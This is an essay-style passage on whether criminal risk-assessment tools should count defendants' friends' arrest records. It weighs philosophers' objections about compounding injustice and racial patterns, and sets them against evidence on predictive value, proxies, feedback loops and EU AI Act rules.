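In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) argues that the history behind a feature does not make it wrong to use. One of his examples is a prison system that gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release. Child abuse has made one prisoner more prone to violence, so he does badly on the test and stays in prison. The prison system would use the same test in a world without child abuse, because it is concerned only with violence.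 Eidelson thinks the system owes this prisoner exactly what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

By this reasoning, it matters whether friends' records would predict crime in a just society. They probably would to some extent, since friends would still influence each other. In that case, the judge who detains Ben is not exploiting an injustice. But if the records are predictive only because police have unjustly concentrated on Ben's neighbourhood, the judge is making use of that injustice. Eidelson agrees that this can be objectionable, because it seems to express acceptance of the injustice.

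Eidelson also describes a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. Someone denies her an opportunity because of a generalization about Black candidates. The decision doesn't add to any earlier wrong against her, but it seems as troubling as if it did. We could likewise suppose that Ben moved to the city last year from a comfortable home and made friends with his new neighbours. If detaining him still seems equally wrong, the objection can't depend on what happened to him in the past.

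Eidelson thinks that part of our unease comes from a more general principle against making life harder for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, also argues that the duty to avoid compounding injustice gets some of its appeal from a separate duty of proportionality. He distinguishes several versions of Hellman's duty and argues that algorithmic decisions rarely break some of them.

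In her published reply, Hellman agreed that racial patterns in inequality are harmful and that we therefore have a reason not to entrench them. But she maintained that individual decision-makers also have a reason not to compound injustice, whatever their actions express. According to Eidelson, she suggested that they may simply have different intuitions. This is a fair description of the dispute. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the prison system using the personality test will probably side with Eidelson about Ben.

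### Inequality that follows race

Eidelson's own objection concerns what he calls patterned inequality, in which members of a recognizable group, such as a race, are overrepresented among the worse off. He argues that patterned inequality does more damage than the same amount of inequality spread at random.

One reason is a process that the legal scholar Samuel Bagenstos calls a "vicious cycle of exclusion". Employers notice that members of a group have fewer skills on average and start using membership to judge applicants quickly. Members of the group see that skills won't help them much and invest less in getting them. The employers' beliefs then become more accurate, and employers discriminate more. Eidelson thinks the same process occurs in other areas of life.

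If Black defendants are more likely to have arrested friends, a court that counts such friends when predicting risk will detain more Black people. An employer who knows that young Black men are more likely to have been in jail may avoid hiring any of them, including men no court has scored. This cycle affects more people than the one through friends' records because it works through the beliefs of employers, landlords and neighbours. It could continue even if detention never made the people detained more likely to commit crimes. No study of risk scores has measured this cycle, so its size is unknown.

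Eidelson's objection is to the harmful effects of the racial pattern, so it would hold even if a judge knew for certain who would reoffend, or if the pattern had arisen innocently. For the same reason, it can support using an accurate feature. He gives the example of a bank whose strict but accurate rules lead to few loans for Black applicants. If looser rules would leave many new borrowers bankrupt, the strict rules may be better for Black people overall. Similarly, if ignoring friends' records would lead to many more Black victims of crime, his argument could favour using those records.

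The objection does little for a white defendant who is as poor as Ben and has the same arrested friends. Eidelson acknowledges that some people who are just as badly off get no help from rules against discrimination, because helping them would not change the pattern. *The Currency of Racial Justice* (2025) questions the emphasis on racial patterns, calling racial equality a "strange focus for the left". A critic who cares mainly about poverty would object to detaining Ben whatever his race.

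### Predictors that people can avoid

Jorgensen's objection is that the judge makes Ben pay for what other people did, because his score comes from the arrests of people who resemble him. Jorgensen doesn't reject all such predictions, but argues that everyone has a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. If a feature can lead to harsher treatment, it has to meet three conditions:

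- People can deliberately control whether they have it.
- People know that the authorities use it, and roughly how, so that they can avoid it or campaign against it.
- Any extra burden that people can't avoid brings larger benefits to the same people who bear it.

Ben has only limited control over whether his friends have arrest records. Where police have arrested most of the young men, avoiding anyone with an arrest may mean having hardly any friends, and Ben can't stop police from arresting a friend he already has. Jorgensen explicitly rules out counting acquaintances with arrest records, along with neighbourhood, income and education, because these features are signs of disadvantage. She thinks affiliation with a violent organization such as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, could be an acceptable predictor, however, because it is closely connected with wrongdoing. Asking whether Ben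 himself belongs to a violent gang would therefore come closer to meeting her conditions than counting his arrested friends.

She also cites Barbara Underwood's 1979 warning against predictors that involve conduct people generally regard as private, even when they can control it. Friendship seems a clear example. If friends' arrests count against people, someone who wants to stay out of jail has a reason to abandon a friend in trouble.

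Some officials would prefer to keep a tool's features secret so that defendants can't manipulate the score. Jorgensen replies that manipulation is a problem only if the feature is weakly connected with crime, people can easily change it, and changing it doesn't change their real risk. By this standard, it would be a problem if Ben lied about his friends, but it might not be if he gave them up. Secrecy would prevent some lying, but it would also stop Ben from knowing what to avoid and his lawyer from challenging the question about his friends.

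Defenders of the safety argument have a good reply on the third condition. Ben lives in the neighbourhood the rule protects, and before his arrest he benefited from 100 fewer offences on its streets. He might have chosen the rule if he had expected to be a victim rather than a defendant. But 80 of every 100 defendants like him would not have offended before trial, and for them the harm of weeks in jail may well outweigh the benefit of a slightly safer street. Jorgensen thinks a general fall in crime can't compensate a particular person for losing protection against the state's power.

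Jorgensen's conditions also exclude age and sex, and age is one of the most useful predictors of reoffending. She doubts that the remaining features would predict street crime well enough to justify using them. Her argument therefore counts against most of the risk assessment tools that courts use today, not just against the question about friends. She is more optimistic about financial crime, where suspects tend to be well off and extra scrutiny harms them less.

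### Counting costs and benefits for the same group

Huq takes the safety of Ben's neighbours more seriously than the other critics do. He proposes judging a criminal justice algorithm by its long-run effect on racial stratification, the ranking of racial groups by wealth, status and opportunity. His test is whether the tool harms a disadvantaged racial minority more than it benefits them, and he counts preventing crime against members of that minority as a benefit.

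Suppose Ben's neighbourhood is Black. In the earlier example, counting friends' records prevents 100 offences against its residents but sends 500 more of them to jail, or five for each offence prevented. If every 100 detentions lead to 10 later offences, the net number prevented falls to 50, or one for every ten detentions. Detaining ten people might be justified to prevent a shooting, but hardly to prevent shoplifting.

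Huq's approach also counts the effects of imprisonment on families. Huq cites research in which one in four Black children had a parent go to prison, and in which a parent's imprisonment was associated with a 49 per cent higher rate of infant death among Black families, with no similar association among white families. This association doesn't establish that imprisonment caused the deaths, and findings about the harm to prisoners' children differ between the Swedish and Ohio studies. The difference matters because Huq's approach weighs harms against benefits, so the result depends partly on whether a parent's imprisonment harms or helps the children.

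The harms occur whether or not Ben would have offended, since his children lose a father either way. Huq therefore does not think mistaken predictions are the right measure of racial fairness, although much of the public argument about COMPAS was about them.

Huq would change the cutoff. For serious violence, he thinks the harm to victims is so large that the same cutoff can apply to everyone. For minor crimes, the effects of detention on families and neighbourhoods matter more, and because he thinks they are worse for Black people, he would require a higher risk before a court detained a Black defendant. The prediction could still take Ben's friends into account, but he would go home if the predicted crime was minor and his risk was only just above the old cutoff. Huq recognizes that US courts would probably object to different cutoffs for different races. He suggests that cutoffs based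 on social and economic position might sometimes have much the same effect.

The test can also support harsher treatment. Huq discusses James Forman's history of Black politicians and police chiefs who called for tougher drug policing to protect their communities. He accepts Forman's evidence that they were wrong about the effects, but writes that if they had been right, a lower cutoff for Black suspects would have been justified. Few critics of risk assessment would go that far, but anyone who relies on consequences for the group has to face the possibility that they justify harsher treatment.

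Huq also doubts that detention is the best protection for Ben's neighbours. He cites Cook and Ludwig's estimate that returning the United States from its 2009 incarceration rate to its 1984 rate, and spending the savings on police, would prevent about 130,000 violent crimes a year. This is a good argument for legislators, but it is less useful to a judge, who can't put the money saved by releasing Ben into policing.

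### What would a judge do without the tool?

A defender of the tool can also argue that if designers remove the question about friends, the judge may still hear from the prosecutor that Ben spends his time with criminals, or may guess it from his address. Nobody would then know how much his friends had affected the decision. A question on a form at least has fixed wording, and researchers can check how well the answers predict reoffending.

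Huq replies that being better than a bad system is not enough, since nobody should praise the Jim Crow laws for being an improvement on slavery. He thinks getting a new system right at the start is especially important because its early effects can be hard to undo. This is a reason to keep improving a tool that does better than judges, not to go back to judges alone.

Jorgensen agrees that the value of a tool depends partly on the alternative, and also on what courts tell judges to do with it. In the worst arrangement, a high score is enough to detain someone but a low score doesn't prevent it. Ben goes to jail because his friends raise his score, and Carl can still go to jail despite his low score because the judge dislikes him. The tool adds its own errors without removing any of the judge's, and makes the decision look objective.

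The moral objections to using friends' records also apply to judges. Hellman's duty covers anyone who uses the effects of an injustice against its victim, and Eidelson says that his concern is not really about algorithms. If the tool wrongs Ben by counting his friends' records, a judge who quietly detains him because of his friends does him the same wrong. Judges might do this unseen, which is a reason to make them explain their decisions but does not show that counting the friends is acceptable.

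### If there is no loop, or if the score brings help

Suppose research showed conclusively that detaining people like Ben causes no later crime, poverty or new records. Or suppose the loop exists, but a high score leads to an offer of drug counselling or help finding work instead of detention. The table applies each position to both cases. The critics do not discuss Ben, so the entries are inferences from their principles.

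| Position | Detaining Ben when there is no loop | Offering Ben help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking objection | No objection | No objection if the help works |
| Hellman | A reason against it, if his friends' records are an effect of injustice to him | No objection |
| Eidelson | Objects if detentions deepen a harmful racial pattern | No objection if it weakens the pattern |
| Jorgensen | Objects | Probably no objection |
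| Huq | Objects if it costs Black people more than it benefits them | No objection if they benefit overall |
| Public-safety defence | In favour if friends' records predict crime | In favour if help prevents as much crime |

Only the forward-looking objection disappears completely without the loop. Huq's objection would also weaken, because the later offences would no longer count among the harms. In the example of Ben's neighbourhood, the number of detentions for each offence prevented would fall from ten back to five, and Huq would have to decide whether that was still too many.

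If the score brought help, Hellman's duty would not apply, because it forbids making a victim's situation worse. Jorgensen's view is harder to apply. She worries about schemes that give benefits, such as release without bail, to people with low scores, because these people have the fewest signs of disadvantage. A court therefore can't satisfy her by saying that it only rewarded Carl and didn't punish Ben. But when the benefits go to people with high scores, they go to the disadvantaged, who then gain from being labeled.

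All of this assumes that Ben can refuse the help. Suppose instead that the court orders counselling and jails him if he misses two sessions. Carl, who has the same offence and the same record, doesn't face this risk because the court hasn't ordered him to attend anything. Ben then has an extra risk of jail because of his friends, and every objection to detaining him applies again.

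## Would leaving the feature out break the cycle?

Anyone who objects to the question about friends because of its later effects has to show that removing it would reduce those effects, and that the gain would outweigh any loss of accuracy. Both depend on what other information the tool uses about a defendant.

### How much the question adds

*Predicting Adult Offender Recidivism* (Gendreau, Goggin and Little, 1996) collected 1,141 correlations between features and adult reoffending from 131 studies. A correlation of 0 means a feature is no help in predicting reoffending, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Criminal companions had an average correlation of 0.18, the same as an adult criminal record and slightly more than age, at 0.15. Complete risk scales averaged 0.30.

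A correlation of 0.18 is useful but far from decisive. If a quarter of defendants reoffend and half have criminal companions, about 33 per cent of those with criminal companions would reoffend, compared with 17 per cent of the rest.

Neighbourhood is a weaker predictor. Goggin, Gendreau and Gray (1998), in *Case Needs Review*, found average correlations of 0.19 for companions, 0.17 for crime in the family and 0.12 for a high-crime neighbourhood. The neighbourhood figure comes from only six correlations, one from a large study that compared growing up in the inner city with growing up in the country. Published studies reported larger correlations than unpublished ones, so the true values may be lower.

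*Thirty Years of Research on the Level of Service Scales* (Olver and Wormith, 2013), a later review of 128 studies of the LSI-R and related questionnaires, reports correlations with reoffending of about 0.21 for companions and about 0.29 for prior offences. The scales correlated most strongly with reoffending in Canada, where psychologists developed them, and least strongly in the United States. Wormith receives royalties from one version of the tool.

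All these figures describe features one at a time. A defendant with arrested friends often has a long record too, so the court may learn little new from the answer about friends. The best evidence on this comes from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington's Offender Accountability Act* (2003), which tested the LSI-R on 22,533 people whom the state had released or put on community supervision.

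The table shows how well some parts of the questionnaire predicted a new felony within two years. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The last column shows how much one extra point on a part multiplied the odds of a new felony when the scores on the other parts stayed the same.

| Part of the LSI-R | AUC | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| Companions | 0.62 | 1.13 |
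| Education and employment | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| Housing | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Family and marriage | 0.56 | 0.98 (could be chance) |
| Finances | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Whole questionnaire | 0.66 | |

For someone with a 25 per cent risk, an extra point for companions raises it to about 27 per cent, and an extra point for criminal history to about 29 per cent. For violent felonies, the analysts could not distinguish the contribution of companions from chance.

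Criminal history alone predicted new felonies as well as the whole LSI-R questionnaire did. The other questions may still be useful, because the LSI-R gives all 54 answers the same weight, and weak questions such as those about money dilute the strong ones. But the analysts raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.77 by adding information the state could already get easily. A designer who dropped the questions about companions could probably gain several times more accuracy from such information than they lost.

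The loss is small on average, but it could matter for particular defendants. Three extra points for companions would raise a 25 per cent risk to about 32 per cent, close to the gap of 8 percentage points between Ben's group and Carl's in the invented example. The true difference could be smaller, because the analysis didn't hold age constant, or larger, because staff had only just started using the questionnaire and may have recorded some answers badly.

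The result that critics of COMPAS cite most comes from Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), in which a formula using only age and past convictions nearly matched COMPAS. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. But friends' arrests probably aren't among the inputs to the COMPAS risk score. If so, neither tool used friends' records, and the comparison can't show what those records would add.

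### The price of using only features that people call fair

In a separate paper, the team behind the 2018 survey measured how accuracy changes when designers drop features that people dislike. For *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 200 people about nine features in the Broward County data, including prior offences, juvenile record, age, sex and race. They scored each set of features by the share of people who considered every feature in it fair, so adding a feature can never raise a set's score.

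They then built a prediction model from each of the 512 possible sets of features. The models were right about 54 to 68 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement came from the number of prior offences, which most people considered fair to use. Juvenile felonies and details of the current charge also had wide support but helped only a little. The next big improvement came from age, but including it meant accepting a set that more than half of the respondents objected to. Accuracy hardly rose after that.

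In these data, respecting people's objections lowers accuracy mostly because it means ignoring age. There was no question about friends, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by dropping one. Unpopular features can differ greatly in how much they add to accuracy, since race added little and age added a lot. Sets of features that most people called fair also led to more equal error rates for white and non-white defendants, because those features had little connection with race. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that this may not be true of other data.

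### Proxies

A tool can partly rebuild an excluded feature from other features that correlate with it. Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants a year from Hillside, which police patrol heavily, and 1,000 from Lakeside, which they rarely patrol. Within two years, police rearrest 50 per cent of the Hillside defendants and 30 per cent of the Lakeside ones. Within each area, people with three or more prior arrests are no more likely to be rearrested than people with fewer. But 70 per cent of Hillside defendants have three or more prior arrests, compared with 30 per cent of Lakeside defendants.

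A tool that asks where people live predicts 50 per cent for Hillside and 30 per cent for Lakeside, and gives prior arrests no weight. If the designers remove the question, prior arrests become useful as a sign of where someone lives. The new predictions are:

- three or more prior arrests: (700 × 50% + 300 × 30%) ÷ 1,000 = 44%
- fewer than three: (300 × 50% + 700 × 30%) ÷ 1,000 = 36%

The average prediction is now 41.6 per cent for Hillside and 38.4 per cent for Lakeside. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 3.2, so the proxy leaves 16 per cent of the original gap in place. In this example, that share is the square of the difference between 70 and 30 per cent, or 0.4² = 0.16. If several features together formed a better proxy, which 90 per cent of Hillside defendants and 10 per cent of Lakeside defendants had, 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the gap would remain.

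The proxy has a larger effect on decisions than on average predictions. Suppose the court detains everyone with a predicted risk of at least 40 per cent:

| Tool | Detained from Hillside | Detained from Lakeside |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about neighbourhood | 1,000 | 0 |
| Uses prior arrests instead | 700 | 300 |

The court still detains more than twice as many people from Hillside. It also detains 300 people from Lakeside who are no more likely to be rearrested than their neighbours.

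A proxy can preserve inequality without preserving a feedback loop, because a loop also requires that harsh treatment change the proxy. Age at first arrest may be a good sign that someone has friends who have been arrested, but it never changes after that first arrest, so later punishment can't raise the person's risk score through it, as it could through the number of prior arrests, which can keep rising.

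Removing the question about friends breaks the narrow loop, in which punishing one person changes a friend's answer. If a court jails Ben, his friend's own prior arrests stay the same unless police arrest the friend too. Without the question, Ben's punishment has no direct effect on his friend's score, whatever proxies the tool still has. But the evidence for that link is weak. The better-supported loop runs through the defendant's own record, and removing the question can strengthen it. In the example, prior arrests had no effect on the prediction until the question was removed, and then they added 8 points. If detention led to more arrests, those arrests would now raise people's scores.

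### When a ban helps and when it hurts

The legal scholar Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that excluding inputs can't fix unequal predictions. If police arrest one group more often, any tool that is good at predicting arrests will predict more of them for that group, whichever inputs it uses. Removing the difference would make the tool worse at predicting arrests.

She adds that leaving out race can harm Black defendants. When she was a public defender in New Orleans, police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, so three past arrests were weak evidence of a Black man's risk. Police hardly ever arrested white men, so three arrests suggested that a white man was unusually likely to be in trouble again. A tool that uses arrests but not race treats the two men alike, which overstates the Black man's risk and understates the white man's.

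Suppose a court has 100 Black and 100 white defendants. Of the 60 Black defendants with three or more past arrests, 18 would be rearrested if released. Of the 10 white defendants with three or more, 7 would be. In both groups, 20 per cent of the others would be rearrested. A tool that leaves out race predicts a risk of 25 ÷ 70, or 36 per cent, for everyone with three or more arrests. Suppose the court considers one missed rearrest as bad as two needless detentions, so it detains anyone with a risk above one in three. The table shows the weighted total of errors, counting each needless detention as 1 and each missed rearrest as 2.

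| Tool without race | Cost, Black defendants | Cost, white defendants | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts past arrests | 58 | 39 | 97 | 19 |
| Ignores past arrests, so the court releases everyone | 52 | 50 | 102 | 2 |

A court that cared only about the total would keep past arrests in the tool, but one that also cared about the gap between the groups might leave them out.

The economics paper *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of conflict in general. A policymaker controls the inputs, and somebody else, who cares only about accuracy, chooses the algorithm. The policymaker may care about accuracy, about equal error rates between two groups, or about both in any proportion. If the algorithm can use group membership, every such policymaker does worse by completely banning any other input that is relevant to the decisions than by passing it on in the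 best coarser or noisier form. For example, the policymaker could let the tool see whether a defendant has any arrested friends but not how many.

If the algorithm can't use group membership, a complete ban on another input can be the best choice for some policymakers. This restriction usually applies in American courts, where there is wide agreement that tools must not use race. The result therefore suggests that a ban on friends' records may be a second-best response to the ban on race, and that asking a coarser question may be better than asking none. It doesn't support a general rule against bans.

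Liang and colleagues treat the error rates as fixed once the algorithm is in place, so their model has no vicious cycle. Adding one can change which tool is better. In the example, counting past arrests leads the court to detain 70 people. If every 100 detentions caused 10 later arrests, those 70 would cause 7, raising the tool's total cost by 14, from 97 to 111. Ignoring arrests would then have the lower total cost, even for a court that doesn't care about the gap.

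### Does the argument prove too much?

If a feedback loop were reason enough to leave out a feature, designers would have to remove defendants' own criminal records before those of their friends. Time in custody adds points in several tools, and detention leads to guilty pleas that raise later scores. Yet nearly every tool counts the defendant's record, and few people in the 2018 survey objected to its use.

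The parts of a record that are most exposed to feedback can also be among the most predictive. Of the criminal-history questions in Washington, the one about new charges or rule violations while under supervision had the highest correlation with new felonies, at 0.21. The answer also depends heavily on how closely an officer was watching. Another question asks whether the person has ever been punished for misconduct in prison. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy pointed out that this combines having been in prison with having misbehaved there, and that the data couldn't show which of them predicted reoffending. If having been in prison is the predictor, the question in effect gives people points for an earlier punishment rather than for anything they did inside.

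One reply is that people choose to commit crimes but don't choose whether police arrest their friends. This is a reason to treat a person's own record differently from their friends' arrests, but it has nothing to do with feedback. If a burglar loses his job because he was jailed and then steals again, the loop is just as strong even though he chose to commit the first burglary. Some entries on a criminal record aren't straightforward choices either, such as a guilty plea from someone who wanted to get out of jail.

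Another reply is based on desert. Someone convicted of a third burglary may deserve a longer sentence than a first-time burglar, while nobody deserves one because of a friend's arrest. But Mayson distinguishes blame, which is a moral judgement about past choices, from risk, which is an estimate of what will happen. A very unlucky person can be as risky as a ruthless one. A judge doesn't need a risk score to consider earlier convictions when deciding what someone deserves. Desert is also no help at a bail hearing, where the court hasn't yet convicted the defendant of the current charge and where the evidence that custody leads to more crime is strongest.

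A better reply is that a feature's usefulness can outweigh the harm of feedback. The defendant's own record supplies most of the LSI-R's predictive power, so it may be worth keeping despite the loop. Friends' records add much less, so even a smaller loop could be reason enough to drop them. Accepting this reply means conceding that finding a loop doesn't settle whether to use a feature. It also means judging the record item by item. A tool could keep convictions for serious crimes and drop time spent in jail and breaches of supervision rules, if dropping them reduced accuracy only slightly.

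### Keeping the answers for help

Courts could keep the question but use the answers only to decide who gets support. Mayson argues that support should be the normal response to a high risk score, because detaining people whose disadvantage made them risky adds to that disadvantage. She would still allow courts to detain the few people who pose an acute threat.

Her main example is a federal court programme in Philadelphia, where she volunteered as a law clerk. It accepts people leaving prison who have a medium or high risk of violent reoffending. At each session they tell a judge how they are getting on, and the judge asks how the court can help. Probation officers, lawyers and volunteers then help with housing, jobs, suspended driving licences and old traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15 per cent of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8 per cent of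 similar people outside the programme. But participants were not randomly assigned, so they may have been more determined to stay out of trouble than the comparison group.

People don't always receive the intended support. In focused deterrence policing, officers are supposed to offer help to the people most likely to be involved in violence, and to threaten them with tougher punishment if they offend. Mayson notes that in practice the help tends to be neglected. Courts would also have to avoid using the answers about friends in custody decisions, which is hard when the answers appear alongside the risk scores, as on the COMPAS results sheet.

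### Predicting something else

Risk tools estimate what will happen to a person under current conditions. In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues argue that researchers should instead study the causes of crime and use the data to find out which interventions reduce it. Suppose a court has one counselling place, and counselling would lower Ann's chance of reoffending from 60 to 55 per cent and Bob's from 40 to 20 per cent. Ranking people by risk would give the place to Ann, but ranking them by the effect of counselling would give it to Bob and prevent four times as much reoffending on average.

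This approach would address the vicious cycle directly if applied to detention, because a harmful effect would appear in the estimate. Friends' records would matter only if they showed whom an intervention works for. But estimating how effects differ between people is much harder than predicting risk. Researchers need trials or natural experiments to measure the average effect of detention, and far more people to tell whether the effect differs between defendants with many arrested friends and those with none.

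More simply, Mayson suggests that tools predict only serious crime, not arrests for minor offences. Police find many minor offences because they are looking for them, so the number of arrests depends as much on policing as on crime. This change would weaken the recording route for every feature at once, including the defendant's own record. But even arrests for violence are an imperfect record of violence, and serious crimes are rare enough to be hard to predict.

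### Letting old records expire

A tool could ignore arrests and convictions after a certain number of years. Old punishments would then stop raising people's scores, and differences left over from past policing would fade faster, as they do in Easton and Weston's model when people more quickly lose ties to friends with records.

An expiry rule for friends' records could backfire. A new arrest of a friend who already has a record doesn't change the answer to the COMPAS question. If the question covered only the past two years, a friend with an old arrest would drop out of the count, but a new arrest would bring them back in. The answer would then depend more on whom police had arrested recently. If detaining one friend led to further arrests in the group, the two-year question would pick up those arrests, most of which the COMPAS question would miss.

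### Changing what a high score leads to

In Washington, the rate of new felonies rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each extra point on the LSI-R. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy found no score at which the rate suddenly jumped, and concluded that there was no obvious place for a cutoff. A court that detains people above a cutoff and releases those below it therefore treats people just on either side very differently, even though their risk is nearly the same.

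A court could instead respond gradually as the score rises, for example with more reminders of court dates or more frequent meetings with a caseworker. Friends' records might still raise the score, but they would rarely decide whether someone went to jail. New York City's supervised release programme works with people who would otherwise have stayed in jail until trial. Caseworkers check in with them monthly or weekly and refer them to services if they want. According to figures that Mayson cites, 85 to 92 per cent of participants came to court in the summer of 2018, depending on the borough, and at least 90 per cent avoided a new felony arrest. These figures show that the programme is workable, but without a comparison group they can't show whether it reduces crime.

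This change weakens every loop that starts with a harsh decision, including the one through the defendant's own record, so it avoids the objection that the argument proves too much. The drawback is that a court that detains fewer people prevents fewer crimes before trial. Removing the question about friends changes much less, but designers can do it without persuading judges to act differently or paying for caseworkers.

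### Where designers have left features out

American agencies have already removed or avoided many of the features that critics object to, usually for reasons other than feedback. The Public Safety Assessment, used at bail hearings, has nine inputs: age, the current charge, any pending charge, and six facts about past convictions, missed court dates and sentences. It includes nothing about friends, neighbourhood, work or income. Its developers left out everything that requires an interview, because interviews take time and the answers added little to what the court records already showed. One input is a past sentence to jail or prison, so the loop through the defendant's own punishment remains.

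The federal prison system uses a tool called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners can use credits to leave prison early. In January 2020, after critics warned about racial disparities, the Justice Department removed two inputs: the person's age at first arrest or conviction, and whether the person had reported to prison voluntarily. People detained before trial could not report voluntarily, so a bail decision could worsen their score in prison. Removing the input removed that effect. Later reviews for the department still found differences between racial groups in how well the tool predicted reoffending.

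Pennsylvania's sentencing commission decided against using past arrests in its risk tool because they predicted reoffending differently for different racial groups. It used past convictions instead, although this made the tool less accurate. According to Mayson, the commission also concluded that it couldn't predict violence well enough to justify giving judges a score for it. Under its 2018 proposal, a score would only identify defendants for whom the judge should order a fuller report before sentencing. The plan still met considerable opposition at five public hearings that December.

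Nobody seems to have tested whether people's later scores, arrests or crimes fell after any of these changes. The same is true in Durham, where police dropped one of the two postcode features from their tool.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates what crime predictions can be based on and how systems learn, but it doesn't ban any feature in all cases. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or from personality traits and characteristics. The preamble lists place of residence and level of debt as examples of these characteristics. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

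Police therefore couldn't use a system that relied only on an address and friends' arrests to score someone they didn't suspect of anything. A tool that scored convicted people on their own records and their friends' arrests would probably be legal, but the Act would treat it as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of what the Act terms "feedback loops", in which biased results influence the data the system uses later.

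An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as policing and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty about feedback also leaves a gap, because it covers only systems that keep learning. A questionnaire with fixed weights is therefore excluded, but a system can create a feedback loop without learning, as the Los Angeles points system did.
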